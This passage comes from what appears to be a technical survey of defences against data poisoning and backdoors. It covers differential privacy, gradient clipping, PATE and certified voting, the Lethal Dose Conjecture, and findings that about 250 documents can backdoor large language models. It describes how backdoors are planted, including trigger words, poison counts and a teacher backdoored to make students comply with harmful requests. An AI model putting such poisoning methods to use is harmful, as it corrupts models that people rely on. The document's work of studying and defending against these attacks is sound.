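None of these attacks was built to get past clipping. Jagielski and colleagues found that existing poisoning attacks performed poorly against clipping even without noise, while an attack designed to withstand clipping remained much more effective. On Fashion-MNIST, training with clipping but no noise has no finite ε, yet a standard backdoor attack could demonstrate an ε of at most 0.11. Testing only with older attacks can therefore badly mislead a developer, because a defence that stops them may still fail against an attacker who knows about it.

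### A language model with three billion parameters

All of these models were small even for their time. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, a software library for testing how defences affect risks they were not designed for, tried DP-SGD on Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned it to classify 67,349 short texts by sentiment, training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random place in some texts and gave them the attacker's label. Each figure is an average over five runs:

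| Poisoned texts | Attack success without DP | Attack success at ε = 8 (accuracy) | Attack success at ε = 1 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% (94.4%) | 1.3% (90.3%) |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% (94.2%) | 2.0% (90.1%) |
| 673 | almost 100% | 54.7% (94.1%) | 50.2% (89.5%) |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% (93.8%) | 98.6% (88.1%) |

A clean model trained without DP had an accuracy of 95.8%. At ε = 8, DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor from 67 poisoned texts and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. It gave no useful protection against 3,367 poisoned texts at either setting.

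Waheed and colleagues say the pattern follows the group-privacy bound, but the bound is far too loose to explain these numbers. Under it, six texts could multiply the attacker's chances by about 400 at ε = 1, and a single text could multiply them by nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The theorem also suggests that training at ε = 1 should protect against about eight times as many poisoned texts as training at ε = 8, but the measured success rates are close together. Their other explanation fits better. Clipping and noise can suppress the gradients of 67 unusual texts, but 3,367 texts are enough for the model to learn what they have in common.

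Training at ε = 8 might also suppress rare safety demonstrations. With 67 examples among 67,349, the model did not learn a new link between an unusual input and a response, and with 673 it did so only about half the time. It might also have failed to learn from the same number of refusals of an equally unfamiliar kind of request. Refusals might need fewer examples, though, because a pretrained model may already have learned something about dangerous requests, whereas "cf" has nothing to do with sentiment. Waheed and colleagues did not test this.

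Average accuracy would not reveal such a failure. The test set had 872 texts, so a loss of 1.5 points means about 13 more errors. If five of the texts belonged to some rare type and the model got all five wrong, accuracy would fall by less than 0.6 points. Studies that break down the results of private training by group find larger losses on rare groups.

Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. It kept attack success between 6.8% and 8.3% however many texts the attacker had poisoned, and lowered accuracy by about two points. Because ONION filters the text instead of limiting influence, extra poisoned texts don't weaken it, but it works only if the trigger is as conspicuous as "cf".

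The same ε can give different results in different experiments. *Osmosis Distillation* (2026) presents a model hijacking attack, which hides an extra task in a model. It tests the attack against DP-SGD on an image classifier at six values of ε from 0.5 to 16. At the strictest settings, both attack success and usefulness fell to around zero or chance. Both began to recover at ε = 4 and were close to their undefended levels by ε = 8. In Llama, DP-SGD had suppressed 67 poisoned texts at that same value. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which computes proven bounds on poisoning damage, reports a similar tradeoff on medical images. Adjusting the clipping setting could raise the accuracy it could certify, but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

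### Limiting feedback during safety training

*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured a backdoor and ordinary safety behaviour in the same models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. The teacher in this experiment refused harmful requests but had a backdoor that made it comply when a trigger appeared. Trained on 1,000 clean prompts and 10 poisoned ones, a student with three billion parameters learned to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger. After 16 passes through the data, it also complied with about 67% of those that contained it.

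Their proposed mitigation, Lazy Defense, limits how strongly the teacher's score for a token can count. The score is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that teacher and student give to the token $y$, and the defence cuts it off at a threshold τ in either direction:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\big(\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y),\ -\tau,\ \tau\big).$$

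Suppose τ = 2 and the student starts to refuse a triggered request. The student gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.9, and the backdoored teacher gives it 0.001. The score is about −6.8, which the defence clips to −2. The two probabilities can be the same when the student starts to comply with an untriggered harmful request, and the defence then clips that score to −2 as well. Capping the score is looser than per-example clipping, because it limits the weight on each token's gradient but not the gradient's length, and it provides no DP guarantee.

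Lazy Defense delayed the backdoor in several settings, including with a smaller student when the poisoning rate was 3% or 5%, but did not reliably prevent it. In one setting with a 5% poisoning rate, its advantage over the same training without clipping shrank in later training passes.

The students still refused most harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so the cap did little damage to the main safety lesson. But that lesson came from 1,000 prompts, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether the cap would also delay a safety lesson taught by only ten.

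## The experiment in which privacy and poisoning hurt the same examples

Most tests of influence limits report average accuracy, which can hide damage to a few unusual examples. In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) instead measured how much each example was hurt by a poisoning attack on an ordinary model, and how much the same example was hurt by private training with no attack.

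### Vulnerability and friendly fire

Vulnerability compares a defended model with an undefended one on the example that the attacker wants misclassified. If $L$ is the loss on that target, then

$$V = \frac{L_{\text{defended}}(\text{poisoned}) - L_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{clean})}{L_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{poisoned}) - L_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{clean})}.$$

Suppose poisoning raises an ordinary model's loss on the target from 0.10 to 0.30. A defended model with a loss of 0.15 after the same attack scores 0.25, and one with a loss of 0.50 scores 2. A perfectly defended model scores 0, and an undefended model scores 1.

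Friendly fire is the damage that a defence does outside the attack's target, or when there is no attack. Oprea and Jagielski define it as the probability, over training runs, that the defence raises the loss on some chosen data by more than a threshold $T$. With $T$ = 0.1, the probability that a model gives the right label would have to fall from 95% to below about 86% to count. Oprea and Jagielski note that a defence which ignores high-loss examples might perform well overall but do damage in regions with few training examples. The chosen data can come from any part of the input space, so a developer could measure friendly fire on rare dangerous requests.

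### Private training without clipping

The private models were logistic regressions trained with objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to the function that training minimises. As ε grows, this term shrinks towards zero and the method approaches ordinary logistic regression, which makes the effect of privacy easier to isolate.

One dataset contained synthetic two-dimensional points spread evenly around a circle. The other contained the handwritten 3s and 5s from MNIST. For each target, the attacker replaced five training examples with mislabeled copies of the target. The number of targets is 100 in the paper's main text but 20 in its appendix.

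| Data | ε | Accuracy | Median vulnerability (middle half of targets) | Median friendly fire, $T$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.5 | 92.0% | 4.32 (3.81 to 5.30) | 0.31 |
| Synthetic | 1 | 95.7% | 2.00 (1.74 to 2.34) | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | 2 | 97.5% | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.27) | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.28 (10.41 to 88.02) | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 1 | 94.9% | 16.52 (9.14 to 57.76) | 0.28 |
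| MNIST | 2 | 97.2% | 9.23 (7.07 to 41.87) | 0.19 |

On both datasets, the private models scored worse than no defence, and stricter privacy increased both vulnerability and friendly fire.

The MNIST vulnerability scores make the damage look worse than it is. Five mislabelled copies among roughly 11,500 images may barely affect an ordinary model, and the score is calculated by dividing by that small effect. If the attack raised an ordinary model's loss from 0.010 to 0.020, a private model with a loss of 0.283 would score about 27 while still giving the right label a probability of 75%.

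A high score also doesn't mean that the poison had more effect on the private model. Vulnerability is the sum of two parts:

$$V = \frac{L_{\text{private}}(\text{clean}) - L_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{clean})}{\Delta} + \frac{L_{\text{private}}(\text{poisoned}) - L_{\text{private}}(\text{clean})}{\Delta},$$

where Δ is the damage that the attack does to an ordinary model. The first part is the harm from private training alone, and the second is the harm that the poison adds. In the earlier example with a score of 2, the private model's loss might have been 0.48 before the attack and 0.50 after it. The poison would then have done only a tenth of the damage that it did to the ordinary model. Oprea and Jagielski do not report the two parts separately.

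Their result is consistent with the theorem of Ma and colleagues, which concerns only the second part because it compares a poisoned private model with a clean private one. Oprea and Jagielski compare the private model with an ordinary one, a comparison they consider more useful for deciding whether to adopt DP as a defence. They see the theorem as more useful where a developer has to use DP anyway, perhaps for regulatory reasons. Rose and Oprea later take a similar view of what DP can guarantee, listing private learners among the established routes to certified robustness. But even a certified private model may predict less well than an ordinary one.

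### Why the same points suffer

Oprea and Jagielski then took 100 points and measured how much a single mislabelled copy of each one raised an ordinary model's loss on it. They also trained 250 private models on clean data and counted how many classified each point correctly. The correlation between this count and the logarithm of the poisoning damage was −0.96 on the synthetic data at ε = 0.5, and −0.83 on MNIST at ε = 1. The points that were easiest to poison were the ones that private models most often got wrong. They point out that, to anyone who needs a right answer on such a point, it doesn't matter whether poisoning or privacy caused the error.

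An example near the decision boundary can be vulnerable to both poisoning and the noise added by private training. Logistic regression gives each example a score $m$, which is positive when the model favours the right label and close to zero near the boundary. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. Suppose one example has a score of 3 and another has a score of 0.5. An attack that lowers both scores by 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.03 for the first example and 0.22 for the second. If private training instead adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, the first score becomes negative about 0.1% of the time and the second about 31% of the time.

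Points with few similar training examples often lie near the decision boundary, because little in the data pushes the model towards the right answer. There is also little data to counteract an attacker's poisoned examples. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) ranked examples by the strictest ε at which private models still classified them reliably. The ranking correlated with other measures of how well the data represents an example, including its distance from the boundary. They explain that clipping and noise hide the signal of rare examples, while signals shared by many examples survive.

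But an example can lie near the boundary without being rare. The synthetic points were evenly spaced around the circle, so none was rarer than another, and the −0.96 correlation probably reflects distance from the boundary. Conversely, some rare examples lie well away from it. Carlini and colleagues looked for images that private models handled badly but that scored well on the other measures. Among the MNIST 1s they found a group that included every 1 written with serifs. Ordinary models classify these well-formed digits confidently, but there are too few of them for a private model to learn. A rare refusal could be similar if an ordinary model learns it securely from a handful of demonstrations. Private training might then lose the refusal even though it was never especially easy to poison.

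In larger models, too, some targets are easier to poison than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), researchers ran 900 attacks on CIFAR-10 images of planes, eight times each. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17.44% succeeded in less than 40% of them. The researchers could broadly tell easy targets from hard ones by how a model behaved while training on clean data. They did not test whether private training hurts the easy targets most.

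The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives a more general reason to expect rare lessons to be fragile. According to the conjecture, if the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples to get a test point right, no defence can withstand more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned samples in a training set of size $N$. If the developer with forty nerve-agent refusals among ten million documents has a model that needs to see ten of them to learn the lesson, it would have to draw about 2.5 million documents to find ten. $N/n$ is then about 4, so no defence could withstand more than roughly four poisoned documents. The conjecture gives only the order of magnitude, but it applies to every defence, including those that don't limit influence.

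The correlation is weaker evidence about safety demonstrations than it may seem, because the targets were test points. The experiment shows where private models make mistakes, not how much they learn from a particular rare training example. The attack also had no trigger. It targeted inputs on which a user would want the right answer, so errors from privacy and errors from poisoning both hurt that user. A backdoor instead affects inputs that contain a phrase chosen by the attacker, which ordinary users have little reason to type. Private training could stop a model from learning to respond to that phrase without harming anyone. The experiment used two-class linear models on images or synthetic points, so it is unknown whether the result holds for a language model learning to refuse.

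### Clipping without noise

Objective perturbation involves no clipping, but each example's influence on the ordinary models was already capped because Oprea and Jagielski had scaled every input to length 1. In the simplest form of logistic regression, the length of an example's gradient is then at most $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the example's label. The comparison therefore mainly tested the effect of adding noise.

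They next trained on MNIST with per-example clipping and no noise. Under the same formula, a clipping limit of 0.2 shortens the gradient of any example whose label the model gives a probability below 80%. A mislabelled copy whose false label gets 5% would have a gradient of length 0.95, and clipping would remove almost 80% of it. A difficult but correctly labelled 3 whose label gets 30% would lose about 70% of its gradient.

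| Clipping limit | Accuracy | Median vulnerability (middle half of targets) | Share of targets where clipping helped | Friendly fire at $T$ = 0.01: median, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.7% | 1 | n/a | 0, 0 |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 (−0.57 to 3.50) | 50% | 0.03, 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 (−0.50 to 2.08) | 60% | 0, 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 (0.01 to 5.00) | 45% | 0, 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 (1.09 to 21.06) | under 25% | 0, 0 |

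Oprea and Jagielski conclude that clipping offers some protection and probably explains much of DP-SGD's success against poisoning. They report that objective perturbation never brought vulnerability below 1. Clipping also caused much less friendly fire, even with a threshold ten times stricter.

The evidence for protection is thin, though. According to the appendix, this experiment had 20 targets, so clipping helped with 12 of them at the best limit. Tossing a fair coin 20 times gives at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. The two sets of vulnerability scores are also hard to compare, because the ordinary MNIST model had a reported accuracy of 100% in the first experiment and 95.7% in this one. And the attack was not adapted to clipping, unlike the one Jagielski and colleagues built the year before.

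Friendly fire also varied between targets. At a limit of 0.2, the median target had none, but for the worst-affected quarter, clipping raised the loss in at least 84% of training runs. These increases may have been very small, since an increase of 0.01 is enough to count. At a limit of 0.05, accuracy fell by almost eight points while at least three quarters of the targets had no friendly fire, so the damage may have fallen on the remaining quarter. A developer who looked only at the median would miss harm to a rare lesson in that group.

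### Whether clipping or noise does the work

Earlier work on federated learning, where the limit applies to each participant's update, produced mixed evidence. The backdoor in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, because the attack worked by sending an unusually large update. Settings strict enough to stop it also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), clipping considerably limited the attacks and a little noise helped further. Oprea and Jagielski acknowledge their account does not explain the benefit of adding noise, and suggest the noise may have affected the optimisation in some undocumented way.

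*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) found the same benefit in a larger set of tests. On handwritten characters, the backdoor worked about 88% of the time without a defense. A clipping limit of 5 cut this to 37%, and adding noise cut it to 16% with little effect on accuracy. Tightening the limit to 3 without any noise was more effective than adding noise at the looser limit, cutting the rate to 7% with accuracy still around 90%. Full DP at ε = 3 cut it to 6%, but accuracy fell to 78%.

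Hong and colleagues had also found that adding noise to clipping reduced the success of single-example attacks further, to 8.97% on shopping records and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. Xu and colleagues tested clipping, noise and both together on BERT, a text model. On film reviews, attack success was 50.1% with clipping at 10⁻⁴, 90.8% with noise, and 33.9% with both. On encyclopedia topics, it stayed above 99% with either one alone and fell to 44.5% with both. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. Tighter clipping had removed both backdoors without noise, so the combination mattered most on the short questions, where no clipping limit worked well. But clipping was less effective than noise in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (2020), where participants hold different features of the same examples.

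Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) replied most directly in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, which tested image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With the clipping limit fixed, adding more noise lowered both attack success and accuracy. The size of each drop depended on the optimiser and learning rate, and they attribute the conflicting results in earlier studies to such settings. When they poisoned a tenth of one CIFAR-10 class, or about 500 images, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept attack success at or below 1%, with accuracy of 88.67% compared with 91.24% for the undefended model.

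They also tested ALIBI, which adds noise to the training labels and protects only the privacy of those labels. It kept attack success equally low, with an accuracy of 89.53%. ALIBI doesn't use gradient clipping, so clipping can't be the only thing that stops backdoors. Still, Oprea and Jagielski seem to be right that the DP guarantee doesn't explain the defence. For 500 poisoned images at ε = 2, the group-privacy bound allows the attacker's chances to grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$, so some feature of the training method that the guarantee doesn't capture must have stopped the attack.

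Razmi and colleagues did not check whether the lost accuracy fell on the examples that were easiest to poison, so their results don't test the correlation. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (2019) is consistent with the correlation, although Oprea and Jagielski list it among the results that conflict with theirs. Private models fit outliers badly because noise hides the contribution of rare training data, and the paper uses this to detect anomalies and backdoor examples. Such a detector would probably also flag a rare refusal, for the same reason.

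## Voting among models trained on separate data

Clipping and noise limit each example's influence on one shared model. A developer can instead train many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote on every answer. Each example then affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote, however badly it corrupts that model.

### Teachers, a noisy vote and a student

The best-known version comes from privacy research. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. It has three steps:

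1. Split the private data into parts that don't overlap, and train a separate model, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Show the teachers an unlabelled public example, count their votes for each label, add random noise to the counts, and pick the label with the highest noisy count.
3. Train a new model, the student, on public examples with these labels, and release only the student.

Changing one private example can change at most one teacher, so at most one vote moves from one label to another. The noise hides a difference that small, which gives PATE a DP guarantee. Each noisy label weakens the guarantee a little, so the student can receive only a limited number of them.

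On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teachers whose individual accuracy averaged 83.86%. The winning label typically led by more than 60% of the teachers, or over 150 votes, so noise with a scale of 20 votes rarely changed the result. A student that received 100 labels reached 98.00% accuracy at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.18% for a model trained without privacy. More teachers allow more noise, but each one then has less data, and eventually the teachers become too inaccurate to agree.

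### Counting the votes an attacker needs

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) keep the vote but drop the noise and the student. They assign each example to a voter using a hash function, a fixed calculation on the example's own content, so a planted example can't move other examples from one voter to another. They also fix the random seeds so that the same data always produces the same voter.

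Suppose ten voters decide whether to refuse a request, and seven vote to refuse and three to comply. One planted example can turn a refusing voter into a complying one, making the count 6 to 4. A second makes it 5 to 5. If ties go to refusing, the decision survives two planted examples, and if ties go to complying, it survives only one. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the number of changes tolerated is

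$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certificate is exact, with no ε or δ, and it shrinks in proportion to the margin, whereas the group-privacy bound loosens exponentially. But altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one voter's data and the new version may go to another's.

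The certificate also covers backdoors. The developer counts the votes on the input with the trigger included, and if the margin is large enough, the planted examples have not changed the answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not cause models trained on clean data to give the wrong answer.

The cost is that each voter learns from very little. The last column of this table gives the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half the test images are both correctly classified and certified:

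| Dataset | Voters | Training images per voter | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

Adding voters increased protection but slightly reduced accuracy on the easy digits. It reduced both on the harder photographs, because voters that are usually wrong rarely produce a wide margin.

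Levine and Feizi avoided most of this loss in a variant for attackers who can change only labels. Every voter learns from all the images without their labels, and each voter gets only a share of the labels. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 44.52% to 89.02%, and the median certificate covered 392 changed labels. Starting every voter from the same pretrained model has a similar benefit. However, an attacker who can poison the shared images or the pretrained model can affect every voter at once, and the certificate no longer applies.

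Other schemes divide the data differently. Bagging gives each voter a random sample, so its guarantees hold only with high probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several voters in a structured way, and certifies more than the simple split does. The standard certificate also assumes that a single changed example can flip a voter's vote to anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the voters to work out how much changed labels can actually affect the votes.

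### Four defences against the same patch

Razmi and colleagues were the first to test PATE against backdoors. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they picked a base class and a target class, put a 4 × 4 patch on half the training images of the base class, and labelled those images as the target class. Without a defence, the model had 91.24% accuracy and the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time.

They compared DP-SGD and PATE with two label-privacy methods, ALIBI and LP-2ST. ALIBI adds noise to the labels and partly corrects for it during training. LP-2ST trains a first model on part of the data, uses it to list the most plausible labels for each remaining image, and randomises only among those. In ordinary randomised response with ten classes and ε = 1, a label stays the same about 23% of the time. If the list has only two labels, this rises to about 73%, but a correct label that isn't on the list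 is always replaced. A rare refusal could be lost this way, since the first model probably wouldn't list refusing as a plausible label.

The PATE experiments used 200 teachers and the form of voting from *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), in which the student learns only from examples on which enough teachers agree. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 180 votes. In the main comparison, with half the base class poisoned, PATE with the threshold and no noise did better than every other method and setting, but without noise it has no DP guarantee. Adding enough noise to stop the attack greatly reduced accuracy, and even at a high noise level ε was 4.

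The certificate doesn't explain this success, because no certificate for 200 voters can cover more than 100 changes. The attacker patched about 2,500 images. Razmi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for the student, which left roughly 2,000 patched images for the teachers. That is about ten each, far more than enough to corrupt all of them. The threshold seems to have worked because the teachers, with only 200 images each, did not all learn the patch equally well. They disagreed about patched images, so those images often fell short of 180 votes and never reached the student.

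For the weaker attack mentioned earlier, on 10% of the base class, they looked for the loosest setting of each method that kept attack success at or below 1%:

| Method | Accuracy | ε | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI | 89.53% | 2 (labels only) | 59 s |
| DP-SGD | 88.67% | 2 | 140 s |
| PATE with threshold, no noise | 85.02% | no guarantee | 220 s |
| LP-2ST | 79.9% | 0.9 (labels only) | 58 s |

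Voting was neither the most accurate defence nor the fastest against this weaker attack, so the ranking depends on how much the attacker can poison. Razmi and colleagues also chose each method's settings by looking at both accuracy and attack success, which a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. Label privacy's guarantee covers only changed labels, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who alters images but leaves their labels correct, as Geiping and colleagues did.

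### Voting on text

Certifying a language model's answer is harder than certifying a label, because each token depends on the ones before it. If poisoning changes the third token, the models vote on the fourth as a continuation of different text. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on one token at a time and continue from the winning text. Any change to the passage must start at some token, so the smallest certificate among the tokens applies to the whole passage.

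They also distinguish between changing an answer and forcing a particular harmful one. Suppose 20 voters choose the first word of a reply to a dangerous request. Ten choose "Sorry", six choose "I", four choose "As" and none choose "Sure". Three corrupted voters are enough to replace "Sorry" with "I", which may be harmless. Making "Sure" win takes six. With five, "Sure" would have five votes while "Sorry" and "I" would share at least eleven, so one of them would have at least six. A guarantee that only rules out the harmful word can therefore cover more corrupted voters.

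In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a language model with one billion parameters, with 100 examples per copy. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to force a different tool call, which is close to the maximum that 500 voters can guarantee. Running the voters one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Retraining only the last three layers made voting about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 changed examples.

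They also trained 20 voters on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between answers. An attacker had manipulated 10% of the dataset to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, in its replies. For a one-billion-parameter model, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.73%. A 10% attack spread over 20 voters reaches all of them, so voting again withstood far more poisoning than its certificate guarantees. Both experiments poisoned only the later training data. The voters all start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model would be in every voter.

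### Lessons that too few voters learn

Suppose the developer has 20 demonstrations of refusing some unusual request, and 200 voters. At most 20 voters receive a demonstration. If nothing else in the data teaches the refusal, the vote will be at least 180 to 20 in favor of complying. A student trained as in PATE would learn to comply, because 180 votes is right at the threshold that Razmi and colleagues used. Clearer or more persuasive demonstrations would not help, because at least 180 voters would still receive none.

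If a hash assigns demonstrations to voters at random and one demonstration is enough to teach a voter, it takes about 139 demonstrations on average to teach half of the 200 voters. If a voter needs five, it takes about 930. Exact copies of a demonstration add nothing under Levine and Feizi's scheme, because they have the same hash and go to the same voter, but under DP each copy can count as a separate example.

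Using more voters to tolerate more poisoning also raises the number of demonstrations an isolated refusal needs. Tolerating 250 planted examples takes at least 500 voters. In a two-way vote, the refusal then needs at least 250 votes, and so at least one demonstration for every planted example tolerated. A narrow win is also vulnerable to poisoning. If a refusal wins by 110 votes to 90, eleven planted examples could overturn it.

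Models that refuse might sometimes still win the vote when they are a minority. If the models vote on whole phrases, those that comply may split their votes among many wordings, while those that refuse use only a few. A pretrained model may also already refuse most similar requests, so the demonstrations would need to change fewer votes. Neither Razmi and colleagues nor Ghitu and Wicker tested how well a vote preserves rare refusals.

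Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, measured what happens to a lesson that some of the voting models never received. They train one teacher model on each data source, such as a vendor, so the defense limits the influence of each source as a whole. The teachers generate new answers together, and a student model trains on them. Under the strictest rule, each possible next token is scored by the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. If three teachers give a token a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, its score before rescaling is 0.001. A quorum of three uses the third-highest probability instead, so the score is 0.9.

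In one experiment, three of four sources taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each source also taught its own unwanted opening word. Under the strictest rule, none of 128 answers contained the joke. With a quorum of three, 104 contained it, and a student trained on such answers produced the joke 115 times out of 128. The unwanted opening words never appeared under either rule.

But the quorum also let harmful behaviour through. In another experiment, between one and three of the four teachers had trained on bad medical advice. With a quorum of three, 1 of 80 answers was bad when one teacher had this training, 13 when two did and 36 when three did. When the rule required all four teachers to agree and otherwise used the original model, students gave bad advice in at most 5% of answers, even when three teachers had learned it.

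Narang and colleagues assume that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. A specialised refusal can easily violate this assumption. If only the developer's safety staff wrote the demonstrations, the refusal has one source, and the method treats it like any other behaviour peculiar to one vendor's data. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can exploit the same rule by posing as several sources.

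### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that every defence faces the same limit of roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples among $N$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples needed to learn the right answer. If so, even a cleverer defence could not protect rare lessons beyond this limit. The paper conjectures that an attacker who knows how the clean data is distributed can reduce the chance of a right answer to that of a random guess by inserting or removing, on average, on the order of $N/n$ examples. Intuitively, if $N/n$ examples are bad, a random draw of $n$ examples will contain about one of them.

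The paper proves this for three kinds of classification:

- **Naming groups.** The inputs already fall into $k$ perfect groups, and the learner only has to find out which name belongs to which group. This takes on the order of $k$ clean examples, and poisoning about $1/k$ of the data defeats any defence.
- **Pure memorisation.** There are $m$ unrelated inputs, and knowing the label of one reveals nothing about the others. Learning takes on the order of $m$ examples, and the attacker needs about $1/m$ of the data.
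- **Overlapping clouds.** Each of $k$ classes forms a round Gaussian cloud of points. The closer the competition between the two nearest classes, the more clean examples the learner needs and the fewer the attacker has to poison.

The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data and happen to guess right. The paper also proves two more general results about telling data distributions apart. Let δ be the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for any event (unrelated to the δ of DP). Telling the distributions apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples, and an attacker can disguise one as the other by changing $\delta N$ examples on average. The same rule is conjectured, but not proven, to hold for every classification task.

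An isolated refusal is closest to the memorisation case. In the earlier example of 40 refusals among ten million documents, the limit was about four poisoned documents because the model needed ten refusals in its training data. If one is enough, the limit rises to about 40, so undoing the refusal takes an attacker roughly as many changes as there are demonstrations.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that $n$ is usually unknown and hard to determine. They also consider the conjecture too pessimistic when attackers can only add examples and want to lower a model's overall accuracy. With 3% poison added, the best known attacks raised a linear classifier's error by less than 4 percentage points on some pairs of digits, but by over 30 on an email dataset. The second objection matters less for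 attacks that try to remove a refusal, because they have a specific target.

If the conjecture is true and the voters learn as efficiently as possible, simple voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Suppose each voter needs 200 examples and the training set has 50,000, which is enough for 250 voters. If 80% of them give the right answer and 20% agree on a wrong one, the margin is 150 votes and the vote tolerates about 75 changes. If voters could do equally well with 100 examples each, there would be twice as many voters and the vote would tolerate twice as many changes. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tested this by training voters on automatically varied copies of their images. At similar accuracy, the certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a dataset of traffic signs.

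Voters that can learn from fewer examples would also need fewer demonstrations to learn a refusal. They might learn an attacker's trigger faster too, but this can't weaken the certificate, which holds even if one planted example is enough to control a voter. Faster learning could matter in attacks like the one Razmi and colleagues tested, where every teacher was trained on poisoned images and the defence relied on some teachers failing to learn the patch.

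## Language models poisoned with 250 documents

Both DP and voting guarantee protection against up to a certain number of poisoned examples, so it matters how many an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) installed a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, using only 250 poisoned documents. It took about as many to backdoor much smaller models. Researchers studying poisoned pretraining data used to assume that the attacker controls a percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

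### The same count at every size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, which made 72 models.

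Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They couldn't do that with a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, because a model without safety training may answer them anyway.

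The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much it raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
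|---|---|---|
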